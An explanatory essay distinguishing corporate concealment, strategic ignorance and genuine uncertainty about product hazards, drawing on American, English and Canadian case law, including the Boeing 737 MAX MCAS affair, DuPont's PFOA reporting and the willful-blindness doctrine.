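# Concealment, strategic ignorance and genuine uncertainty about what a product can do

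## Three ways of not telling what a product can do

Companies often tell the public that they have no evidence that a product has some harmful property. Such a statement may reflect concealment, where the company knows of the property and does not disclose it. It may reflect strategic ignorance, where the company has avoided finding out because the answer could be expensive. Or it may reflect genuine uncertainty, where the company has investigated properly and still cannot tell. Lawyers, philosophers, economists and sociologists have written about the differences, often with hazardous products such as asbestos, tobacco and industrial chemicals in mind. Outsiders struggle to tell which case they are looking at, because a company in any of these positions can publish the same words.

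Suppose three firms that sell solvents each publish the statement, "We have no evidence that our product can cause liver cancer." Firm A is withholding a positive test result. Firm B's managers thought their solvent could probably cause liver cancer, and they cancelled a scheduled test. Firm C ran the best available test and found nothing.

Firm A's sentence is a lie. Firm C's is true, and even modest, since a clean result on a good test is some evidence that the solvent does not cause cancer. Firm B's is true only if "evidence" means test results. The managers must have had some reason for thinking X likely, perhaps that a related chemical gives rats tumours, and in everyday speech such a reason counts as evidence. A careful lawyer could still defend the sentence on the narrower reading.

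Doctors have the same trouble with a near-identical phrase. Braithwaite, in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2013), a JAMA essay on evidence-based medicine, objected to "there is no evidence to suggest" because it can mean either that research has proved a treatment useless or that the research is too thin to tell. One of the four meanings the essay lists, as quoted in the BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013), closely fits firm B: the studies are inconclusive, but what the speaker already knows points towards X. A patient who knew which meaning the doctor had in mind might decide differently.

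### Three questions behind the sentence

Nobody can sort the firms by studying the sentence itself. Three questions about its background do the job:

1. What did the firm believe about X?
2. What did it do about finding out?
3. What did it lead others to think?

(A firm has no mind, so "believe" is shorthand for what the people who run it believe. The shorthand works well enough for a small firm.)

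Concealment means keeping a known fact from others by lying, telling a half-truth, or staying silent despite a duty to speak. Firm A's conduct counts as concealment because of what the firm believed and the impression it gave, whether it found its result by diligence or by accident.

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to acquire information because having it would be harmful, for example through liability, regulation or lost sales. What matters most is the inquiry and the reason for stopping it. If firm B had cancelled because the laboratory flooded, and had booked another, its ignorance would not be strategic. The philosophy paper *You Oughta Know* discusses consumers who prefer not to learn how their purchases were produced, and identifies two motives: keeping plausible deniability and keeping a good opinion of oneself. The first clearly applies to companies too. Some scholars use the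 term more broadly. In an interview with New Humanist, the sociologist Linsey McGoey defined strategic ignorance as the ability to exploit unknowns to gain or keep power, and contrasted this with how psychologists and behavioural economists use the term, to mean the personal avoidance of uncomfortable facts. McGoey's definition could also cover firm A, which exploits what the public does not know, whereas the narrower sense distinguishes A from B.

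Genuine uncertainty means not knowing something that reasonable inquiry has not revealed or could not reveal. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) helps to identify it by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Some questions are "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that can be asked of science but that no feasible experiment can answer. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to dose three million animals and keep three million more for comparison. Other uncertainty is "preventable", meaning that it persists only because nobody made a reasonable investment in research. Firm B's uncertainty was preventable, but so is that of a firm that never thought about X, which is careless rather than strategic.

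It is harder to judge the impression that a true sentence leaves, a question the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) considered in a case about the company Omnicare. In the document that a company files before selling securities to the public, Omnicare had stated that it believed it was obeying the law. Pension funds sued, alleging that it had violated anti-kickback rules. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a reasonable investor also assumes that such an opinion has some basis. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, the statement can mislead even though the belief is honest.

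"We have no evidence" is a statement about what the firm has on file, not an opinion, so the ruling does not cover it directly, but the reasoning easily extends to it. A reader of firm B's sentence assumes that somebody looked for evidence, much as the investor assumes that somebody asked a lawyer. The Court found the same principle in the ordinary law of misrepresentation, where it applies most strongly to a speaker who has special knowledge that the listener lacks, and a manufacturer usually has such knowledge.

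The rule has limits that protect firm C. A company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved, and by the same logic firm C need not publish every technician's hunch. The Court also accepted that relying on consistent industry practice might sometimes satisfy a reader's expectations. This concession is awkward for products, because in an industry where nobody tests, and where readers know it, a firm that has not tested misleads them less.

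### Mixed cases

Few real firms fit the pattern of A, B or C exactly. A firm with firm B's motive can make itself look like firm C by choosing a test too weak to find anything. If a chemical raises the risk of an illness only slightly, a study that follows a few hundred workers will probably miss it, and the firm can then truthfully announce a clean result. But weak tests are also common without any intent to mislead. Wagner cites a 1984 review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which judged 57 of 170 toxicity tests on commercial chemicals inadequate. Judging a firm's efforts to find out therefore requires asking how good its test was and why the firm chose it.

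In a large company the knowledge may be scattered among staff, so that no one person holds what firm A has in its drawer. This can happen by accident or by design. Teichman, Gummadi and colleagues, in a chapter on the institutions behind deliberate ignorance, discuss how organisations can use their structure to compartmentalise information. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, 2022) studies workplaces where people ignore cues that ought to make them think. It distinguishes this more ordinary behaviour from the single, top-down strategy that scholars attribute to the tobacco companies. An outsider who finds that "the company" did not know should consider both accident and design as possible explanations.

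A firm can also go beyond denial and manufacture uncertainty, which means creating or exaggerating public doubt about a matter on which the evidence, often the firm's own, is strong. This frequently accompanies concealment, but a firm with no results of its own can still attack other people's. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating information and spend money to discredit public research that suggests harm.

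### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law has its own way of grading what a person knew. In the United States the usual reference is the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for legislatures to adopt or adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. Words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" had no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, so the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to use four defined terms instead.

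A person acts *purposely* when they consciously aim to cause the result, as a solvent maker would if it wanted its customers to get cancer. A person acts *knowingly* when they are aware that a fact exists or, where the law concerns a result, that the result is practically certain. A person acts *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A person acts *negligently* when they fail to notice such a risk but should have, and the failure departs grossly from reasonable care. Proof of a more culpable state satisfies a law that requires only a less culpable one.

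Firm A knows that its solvent causes cancer. Firm C is not even negligent, if its test was sensible. The firm that never thought about X is negligent if any competent maker would have thought about it. Firm B is arguably at least reckless, because its managers saw the risk and went on selling, and the availability of a test makes the risk harder to justify. The law may even treat firm B as knowing. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. American courts reach a similar result through willful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Whether the law treats firm B like firm A may therefore depend on whether its managers thought the probability of X was 30% or 90%.

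One firm can act with several levels of culpability at once, because the Code requires a mental state for each element of an offence separately. Firm A might know that the solvent is carcinogenic, deceive its buyers on purpose, and be reckless about whether any of them falls ill.

Ignorance is a defence under the Code when it rules out the mental state that the offence requires. Taken alone, that rule would reward firm B. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Sarch argues that if ignorance always excused, people would have a clear incentive to commit crimes while oblivious, and that courts need doctrines to counteract that incentive.

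Disputes over what firms say about products are often civil rather than criminal, and the same terms can have different thresholds in civil law. An ordinary civil suit for negligence does not require the gross lapse that the Code does. Under the securities provision in the Omnicare case, a misleading omission is enough for liability, even without a guilty state of mind.

### A duty to disclose and a duty to test

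Saying nothing and testing nothing are both omissions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is criminally liable for an omission without any accompanying act only if the law defining the offence expressly provides for it or another law imposes a duty to act. All three firms in the example spoke, which makes them easier to hold liable. Had they stayed silent, firm A would have committed a legal wrong only if it had a duty to disclose what it already knew, and firm B only if it had a duty to test what its product does. A legislature can impose either duty without the other.

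American right-to-know laws are the clearest case of disclosure without testing. A federal statute makes firms report their releases of hundreds of listed chemicals each year, and by the mid-1990s California's Proposition 65 required warnings about more than 600 chemicals. Neither law requires safety research. The National Research Council's review found no toxicity information for about 80% of an estimated 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce, though Wagner infers that the public and legislators assumed the research already existed. Such laws may even discourage testing, because firms don't have to report hazards they haven't discovered.

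Judges have recognised a duty to test, though it is weaker than its name suggests. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court declared that a manufacturer "has a duty to test and inspect his product", and courts traditionally expect the amount of testing to match the possible danger. *Vassallo v. Baxter*, a 1998 Massachusetts case over silicone breast implants, shows how the duty works in practice. Until then, the state's warranty law had presumed that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product, including risks that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale. The state's Supreme Judicial Court abandoned that rule, reasoning that law should demand only what people are capable of doing. A manufacturer would now be liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable or reasonable testing would have revealed it. The court drew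 on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, which treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have shown.

Firm C benefits from this rule, but Firm B does not if a reasonable maker would have run the test it cancelled, because the law then treats B as if it had the result. But it is hard to prove what that result would have been. The Massachusetts court agreed with the defendants that failure to test is not a separate ground for liability and only supports a claim about design, manufacture or warnings. An injured customer must also show that the solvent caused the cancer, which is often what the missing research would have established. Wagner regards this as circular, since the firm escapes liability through a gap in the evidence that it created. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes liability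 rules that would require companies to disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

### Who relies on the firm's word

Customers tend to interpret all three firms' statements as meaning what firm C means. Wagner reports that consumers appear to assume most products are safe whether or not anyone has tested them, so the market does little to reward a firm that tests. A court that orders firm A to hand over its files will get the test result, but the same order to firm B may produce a record of a cancelled booking and perhaps an awkward email. A regulator has to match the rule to the firm, because a reporting requirement works on A but has no effect on B, while a testing requirement gains little from C, which has already done the best available test.

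Directors may hear the sentence from their own staff. In a study of nine companies that Wagner cites, George Eads and Peter Reuter observed that many different people handle design work and that individual managers have reasons to get a product to market. In these conditions, senior officials can wrongly believe that someone in the company has done the safety testing. A board that believes this may approve "we have no evidence" in good faith, thinking that it runs firm C.

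## Concealment of what a firm already knows

Proving concealment takes several steps, even against Firm A, the solvent maker with an undisclosed positive cancer test. A critic must show that the firm possessed the fact and kept it from others by a lie, a half-truth or a silence that broke a duty to speak. The fact must also be material, which roughly means that a reasonable person in the listener's position would probably have thought it important. A suit for fraud also requires scienter, meaning guilty knowledge or intent, so a clerk who accidentally drops a page from a filing has not committed fraud.

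### Lies, half-truths and silence

People can do as much damage with a misleading true statement as with a lie, and some laws allow it. Patrick Thompson took out three bank loans totalling $219,000, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, he told the government's loan collectors that he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under a statute against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the lower courts' view that a misleading statement was enough to convict. Its opinion gives the example of a surgeon who misleads a patient without saying anything false, by telling them "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of those patients died.

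The justices left it to the lower court to decide whether Thompson's words were false in context. Thompson conceded that they would have been false as an answer to the question "did you borrow $269,000?", the approximate sum on his bill with interest. Whether a statement is false can therefore depend on the question it answers. If firm A's brochure says that a study found no tumours, the statement is true but misleading. If a regulator asks whether any study found tumours and firm A gives the same reply, it has in effect answered "no".

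American securities law also covers half-truths, and the Supreme Court set a limit on that coverage in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a bulk liquid storage business, and the liquids it stored included a heavy fuel oil containing nearly 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

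Investors sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of facts needed to keep a company's statements from misleading. They argued that a company breaks this rule if it breaks Item 303, a separate regulation that requires companies to disclose known trends reasonably likely to affect their income. The Court unanimously disagreed. Investors must identify something the company said that the omission made misleading. A "pure omission", where the company says nothing on the matter, does not count even if another regulation required disclosure. Powell (2024), in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements*, quotes the Court's illustration, which compares a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

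The investors objected that companies would gain "broad immunity" for hiding what the law required them to disclose. The Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can still enforce Item 303. Congress can also punish silence when it wants to. The Court pointed to the provision at issue in the Omnicare case, which makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the filing it covers.

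Even so, the ruling gives a firm with bad news a reason to say as little as possible. Public companies find that hard because they have to describe their business. According to Law360's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Moab Partners, L.P., et al*, the appeals court let the Macquarie suit go ahead in August 2024, finding that the Supreme Court's decision had little impact on its own earlier ruling.

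### Why "we do not know" can be a lie

A firm that says it does not know something is making a claim about itself. Whether the claim is true depends on what is in the firm's files and what its employees know. If an engineer has measured the speed at which a system switches on and then tells a regulator that he does not know it, he has lied, just as he would have by giving the wrong speed.

Firms can obscure what they know in two ways. They can require very strong evidence before they claim to "know" something, so that firm A, with one positive rat study, says it does not know whether its solvent causes cancer in people. That is strictly true but misleading, because most listeners will conclude that the firm has little evidence. Firms can also be vague about who "we" refers to. A press officer who has asked nobody in the laboratory can sincerely say "we do not know". Outsiders can rarely check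 for either practice without seeing internal messages, which prosecutors obtained in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most of what follows comes from the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing. The company signed the agreement in January 2021 and accepted the statement as true. Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient successor to the 737 NG. Two separate groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to evaluate it. One judged whether the plane was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training 737 NG pilots would need.

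Boeing wanted this second group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" generally meant time in a full-flight simulator, which would have cost airlines much more and made the MAX harder to sell. Boeing estimated its own savings from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million. In 2014, one of the two technical pilots who dealt with the training group wrote to the other that "nothing can jepordize [sic] level b".

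The MAX had larger engines than the NG, and they made its nose pitch up in a sharp corkscrew turn at high speed. Passenger flights would not normally make such a turn, but the plane had to handle it properly to be certified. So Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS could activate only in that manoeuvre, which was true of the original design.

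Boeing then widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could activate. It had worked only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound). Now it could activate from about Mach 0.2 when the plane registered a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). That covered nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group, which provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016 based on the old description.

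On 15 November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". The colleague was right by the definition of lying given above. Boeing's admission of concealment covers what the two men did after this exchange.

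A week later a Boeing employee sent the training group edits to its draft report. The chief pilot had proposed deleting a reference to MCAS "since it's outside normal operating envelope", and in January 2017 he reminded the group to delete it. The group had agreed to the deletion when it believed that MCAS worked only in one extreme manoeuvre, and the emails did not correct that belief. His stated reason could be defended on the ground that a high angle of attack is unusual on a passenger flight. Prosecutors described the two pilots' conduct as misleading statements, half-truths and omissions. The group's report came out in July 2017 with Level B training, and neither it nor the airlines' pilot manuals mentioned MCAS.

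Silence alone would have been enough here, because the technical pilots were responsible for giving the group all relevant information and knew that the group relied on them. Their messages also help to show that the information was material. In an email about another flight-control change, five days before the simulator session, the chief pilot wrote that telling regulators about a new difference "would be a huge threat" to the training decision.

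On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. Investigators found that faulty sensor readings had triggered MCAS on both flights. According to the facts that Boeing accepted, the second technical pilot falsely told an FAA employee between the crashes that he had not previously known about MCAS's wider range.

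#### What the courts did

Boeing was charged with conspiracy to defraud the United States under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company meets certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty, about a tenth of the total, matched the saving on simulator training. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

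In October 2021 prosecutors indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, on six counts of fraud, two of which did not reach trial, FlightGlobal reported. A jury acquitted him of the other four on 23 March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Flying reported that one juror suggested the affair was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". No other Boeing employee faced criminal charges.

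The verdict and Boeing's admission answer different questions, though they are hard to reconcile. Boeing's agreement bound only the company, and the one jury to consider Forkner's intent found that the evidence did not prove he meant to deceive. The acquittal does not change the fact that the training group made its decision without knowing what MCAS could do, but it does mean that the account of the pilots' motives rests on Boeing's admission rather than on a jury's finding.

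In May 2024 the government declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud compliance programme. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, but the court rejected it that December, according to the case history in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. They replaced it with the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), in which Boeing again admitted the facts and acknowledged that they amounted to a crime. Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

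Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said he had no authority to reject the deal, even though it "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. In May it declined to rehear the matter, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. By then Boeing had twice admitted responsibility, and no court had convicted anyone.

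Boeing's directors faced a separate suit from shareholders in Delaware. Delaware law can hold directors liable even when they never received a fact, and so could not have concealed it, if in bad faith they made no effort to set up a system that would bring them such facts. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed that claim to proceed. The shareholders alleged that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems upwards. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the parties settled for $237.5 million before trial. Boeing had already created a permanent safety committee of the board by January 2021, when the Department of Justice listed it among the company's remedial measures. In August 2026 Boeing won dismissal of a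 later Delaware suit over the 2024 blowout of a door plug on an Alaska Airlines jet, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reported.

### DuPont and the duty to report

A firm can also break the law by withholding test data, even if it says nothing misleading. DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that persists in the body, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty does not apply if the company knows that the EPA already has the information.

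According to the EPA, DuPont had blood results in 1981 showing that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her fetus. It later found the chemical in local drinking water, and by 1991 it knew of levels above its own exposure guideline. The EPA alleged that DuPont had reported none of this when it should have. DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $10.25 million, which the EPA called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

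A firm can conceal evidence of a danger while being genuinely uncertain about the danger itself. DuPont's managers may have been sincerely unsure in 1981 whether PFOA made people ill, but they still had a duty to hand over the blood results. A panel of epidemiologists announced probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, only in 2011 and 2012. The EPA did not need to show that DuPont knew of these harms. It also did not need to find a misleading statement, which the investors in Macquarie had to do.

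But section 8(e) applies only to information that a company "obtains". A competitor that used PFOA and never tested blood would have had no blood results to report, so DuPont faced legal trouble over its results because it had done the tests. Item 303 has the same limit, since it covers *known* trends.

### A result the firm doubts

Suppose firm A's rats developed tumours, but its toxicologists honestly believe that contaminated feed was to blame. The firm does not know that its solvent causes cancer, but it does know that a test came back positive. If it says "We have no evidence", it hides that result. It could disclose both the result and its doubt by saying "one study found tumours, and we think the feed was contaminated". The toxicologists' honest belief is a good defence if the firm is accused of hiding a hazard, but it does little to excuse hiding the study.

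Whether the firm must volunteer the study depends on which reporting duty applies. Under EPA guidance from 1978, companies should not wait for conclusive proof before reporting, but the evidence should reliably link the effect to the chemical. Tumours caused by contaminated feed would not meet that standard. However, a firm may be tempted to call any unwelcome result an artefact. If it sincerely believes that explanation, it will repeat the study with clean feed and be just as suspicious of studies that favour the firm.

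The MCAS case includes a small example of this problem. In the November 2016 chat, the chief pilot said his explanation of what he had seen came from a simulator engineer, so he might have wondered whether the simulator was at fault. According to the Department of Justice, at around that time he asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could activate outside the high-speed turn, and after that it would have been hard to keep blaming the simulator.

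### A result that one engineer knows

Suppose a single engineer at firm A has seen the positive test and told nobody. The chief executive, who says "we have no evidence" and believes it, is not lying. The engineer is concealing the result if it was their job to pass it on. Whether the *firm* is concealing it depends on whose knowledge counts as the firm's. The EPA's 1978 guidance on section 8(e) sets a demanding standard, under which a company has obtained information once any employee capable of appreciating its significance has it. Prosecutors held Boeing responsible for what two employees did, on the ground that they acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly to benefit the company. Some courts have gone further and added together what different employees know.

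The months before November 2016 are harder to classify. Some people at Boeing knew that MCAS had a wider range, but the technical pilots who briefed the training group apparently did not. Saying that Boeing knew all along and hid the change means counting one department's knowledge as the whole organisation's. By that standard the FAA knew too, because Boeing had told the agency's airworthiness staff.

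## Willful blindness in law

The law of concealment catches firms that have something to hide, but firm B cancelled its cancer test, so it has no result in its files and its managers can truthfully testify that they never learned the answer. Many statutes punish only people who act "knowingly", which would let firm B escape. To prevent this, courts use the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing something if they strongly believed it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The traditional justification, which philosophers dispute, is that such people are as culpable as those who know. Judges also disagree about how strong the belief must be and what counts as avoidance, and either question could decide the case of a firm that skipped a test.

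### From a Nashville bank to a hidden compartment

The doctrine emerged in English courts around the 1860s. In 1882 an American trial judge told a jury that it was a "great misapprehension" to think a person could close his eyes to all sources of information and then plead that he saw nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed a similar idea in 1899, in *Spurr v. United States*.

Spurr was the president of a bank in Nashville. Between December 1892 and February 1893 he certified four cheques, worth $95,641.95, for a firm of cotton dealers whose account was overdrawn. Certification committed the bank to paying them. The bank failed that March, and a jury convicted Spurr of willfully certifying cheques that the customer had no money to cover. His defence was that each time he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk, who told him the account held enough. Other evidence suggested that the cashier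 had misrepresented the account to Spurr and the bank's directors.

The U.S. Supreme Court said that a jury may presume "evil design" if a bank officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money is there, or is "grossly indifferent" to his duty to find out. But it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not properly explained "wilful" when the jurors asked for guidance. Spurr's defence shows one limit of the doctrine. A chief executive of a solvent maker who asks the laboratory for its results and believes a false answer is not wilfully blind, because the laboratory deceived her.

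The *Model Penal Code* tries to capture the doctrine in section 2.02(7), which treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, but does not require that the person avoided learning the truth. A manager who thinks a defect highly probable and keeps selling the product therefore counts as knowing about it, whether she avoided an inquiry or never had the chance to make one.

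Avoiding knowledge was central to the best-known American case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Charles Jewell had driven a car across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said he had not known about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had reason to suspect what was in it. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a "conscious purpose" to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction.

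Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, dissented, objecting that the instruction did not mention a high probability and did not tell jurors to acquit a man who actually believed the car was clean. The court's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, covers both points.

### The copied deep fryer

The modern American test for willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court patent case. SEB, a French company, invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool, patented it in the United States in 1991 and sold it there very successfully. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it carried no U.S.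 patent markings.

Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent, and in August 1997 he wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Sunbeam began selling the copies and undercut SEB. In March 1998 SEB sued Sunbeam, which told Pentalpha about the suit the next month. Pentalpha then supplied two more American companies.

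SEB settled with Sunbeam and sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of SEB's patent before April 1998. The appeals court had ruled it enough that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed.

Eight of the nine justices rejected that standard, which they called deliberate indifference, for two reasons. A known risk can be small, whereas a willfully blind person must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists. And a person can be indifferent without doing anything, whereas a willfully blind person must take deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact. These two requirements, the majority reasoned, keep willful blindness separate from recklessness and negligence. (In tracing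 the doctrine's history, the majority quoted the words in *Spurr* about purposeful ignorance but left out "grossly indifferent", which sounds much like the standard it was rejecting.)

Pentalpha still lost. It had researched the American market and thought SEB's fryer good enough to copy almost whole, which suggested that it expected the fryer to be patented. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US markings. The majority thought his failure to tell the lawyer about SEB's fryer was even stronger evidence, and could imagine no motive for it except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about the fryer, Sham said only that a patent search is not an easy job and that this was why he hired lawyers to do it.

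A firm that commissions a safety study but hides from the laboratory the ingredient it is worried about does much the same as Pentalpha. It will probably get a clean report, but the report will count against it in court.

Kennedy, now on the Supreme Court, dissented again. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, and judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. He argued that a person can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He thought legislators should decide whether to treat blindness like knowledge. He objected that the majority seemed to approve the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge, without having heard from criminal defence lawyers. Several federal appeals courts have since applied the two-part test in criminal cases.

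Kennedy thought some defendants like Pentalpha should still be liable, because a jury could often infer actual knowledge from a person's efforts to avoid proof. He also thought the majority had wrongly assumed that knowledge requires certainty. On that view, a firm that is 90% sure of a defect, with good reason, may know about it, and a court can find that it does without a special doctrine.

### Blind eyes in England and Canada

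English judges speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who is supposed to have put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). In May 1990, two days after the *Star Sea* left Nicaragua for Belgium, fire broke out in its engine-room workshop. After about two and a half hours the master decided to use the ship's carbon dioxide system, but it failed to put the fire out.

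In *Manifest Shipping*, the insurers had a defence if the owners had knowingly sent an unseaworthy ship to sea. They argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to two faults, an incompetent master and defective dampers, the flaps that cut off a fire's air supply. The House of Lords rejected the argument because the trial judge had not found that the owners suspected either fault. Lord Scott defined blind-eye knowledge as a suspicion that certain facts may exist, combined with a decision not to take any step to confirm them. He added that the suspicion must be firmly grounded and directed at specific facts, and that vague unease is not enough.

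English courts still use the idea of willful blindness, which helped decide *Lakatamia Shipping Co Ltd v Nobu Su/Hsin Chi Su* (2025) in the Court of Appeal in November 2025. A court had frozen the assets of Nobu Su, a businessman who owed more than $47 million. Mr Chang, a director of several of Su's companies, passed on an instruction that moved about $26.7 million out of the creditor's reach. The trial judge was not satisfied that Chang had known about the debt or the freezing order. The appeal judges found this incredible, since Chang was a director of at least three companies that the order bound. They held that if he really did not know, it could only be because he had deliberately turned a blind eye, and that this was enough to make him liable.

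Canadian law emphasises a person's reason for not asking. In *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), a man who had terrorised his former partner claimed he believed that she had consented to sex. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a person is willfully blind if he sees the need for an inquiry but declines to make it because he does not wish to know the truth. It distinguished this from recklessness, in which a person sees a risk and goes ahead anyway.

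### Deliberate ignorance in the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the federal government, defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard". The Supreme Court interpreted this definition in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Two pharmacy chains were accused of reporting inflated prices to public health programmes that had asked for their "usual and customary" prices. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous, and that they could not have acted knowingly if a reasonable person could have read it in a way that made their claims true.

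The justices unanimously disagreed. The test is what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, and a lawyer cannot excuse the defendant later with an interpretation it did not hold at the time. They described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm whether it is. "Substantial risk" is a lower threshold than the "high probability" in *Global-Tech*, so a firm that certifies to the army that its solvent meets a safety specification can be liable on weaker suspicions than a firm facing an ordinary charge of acting knowingly.

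### How high is a high probability?

*Global-Tech* gives no percentage, but it describes the willfully blind defendant as someone who "can almost be said to have actually known", which suggests a figure well above half.

Suppose two firms make pressure cookers, and engineers at both worry that the lid can fly off in use. Managers put the chance of such a defect at 90% at the first firm and 20% at the second. Both firms cancel a test because they do not want the result on file.

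The first firm satisfies both parts of the legal test, so if the lid turns out to be defective, the law will treat the firm as having known. The second firm acted from the same motive, but its managers thought the lid four times as likely to be sound as defective. They cannot be said to have almost known of a defect, and avoiding a test of the lid does not make up for their lack of the required belief.

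That leaves recklessness. A court could well call the second firm's managers reckless, because they consciously ran a 20% risk that their product would scald people when a test could have settled the matter. They would not be reckless if the only risk were a squeaky lid. A firm that thinks a defect is 20% likely is therefore at most reckless. A firm at 60% is harder to classify, because it thinks a defect is more likely than not but is far from sure.

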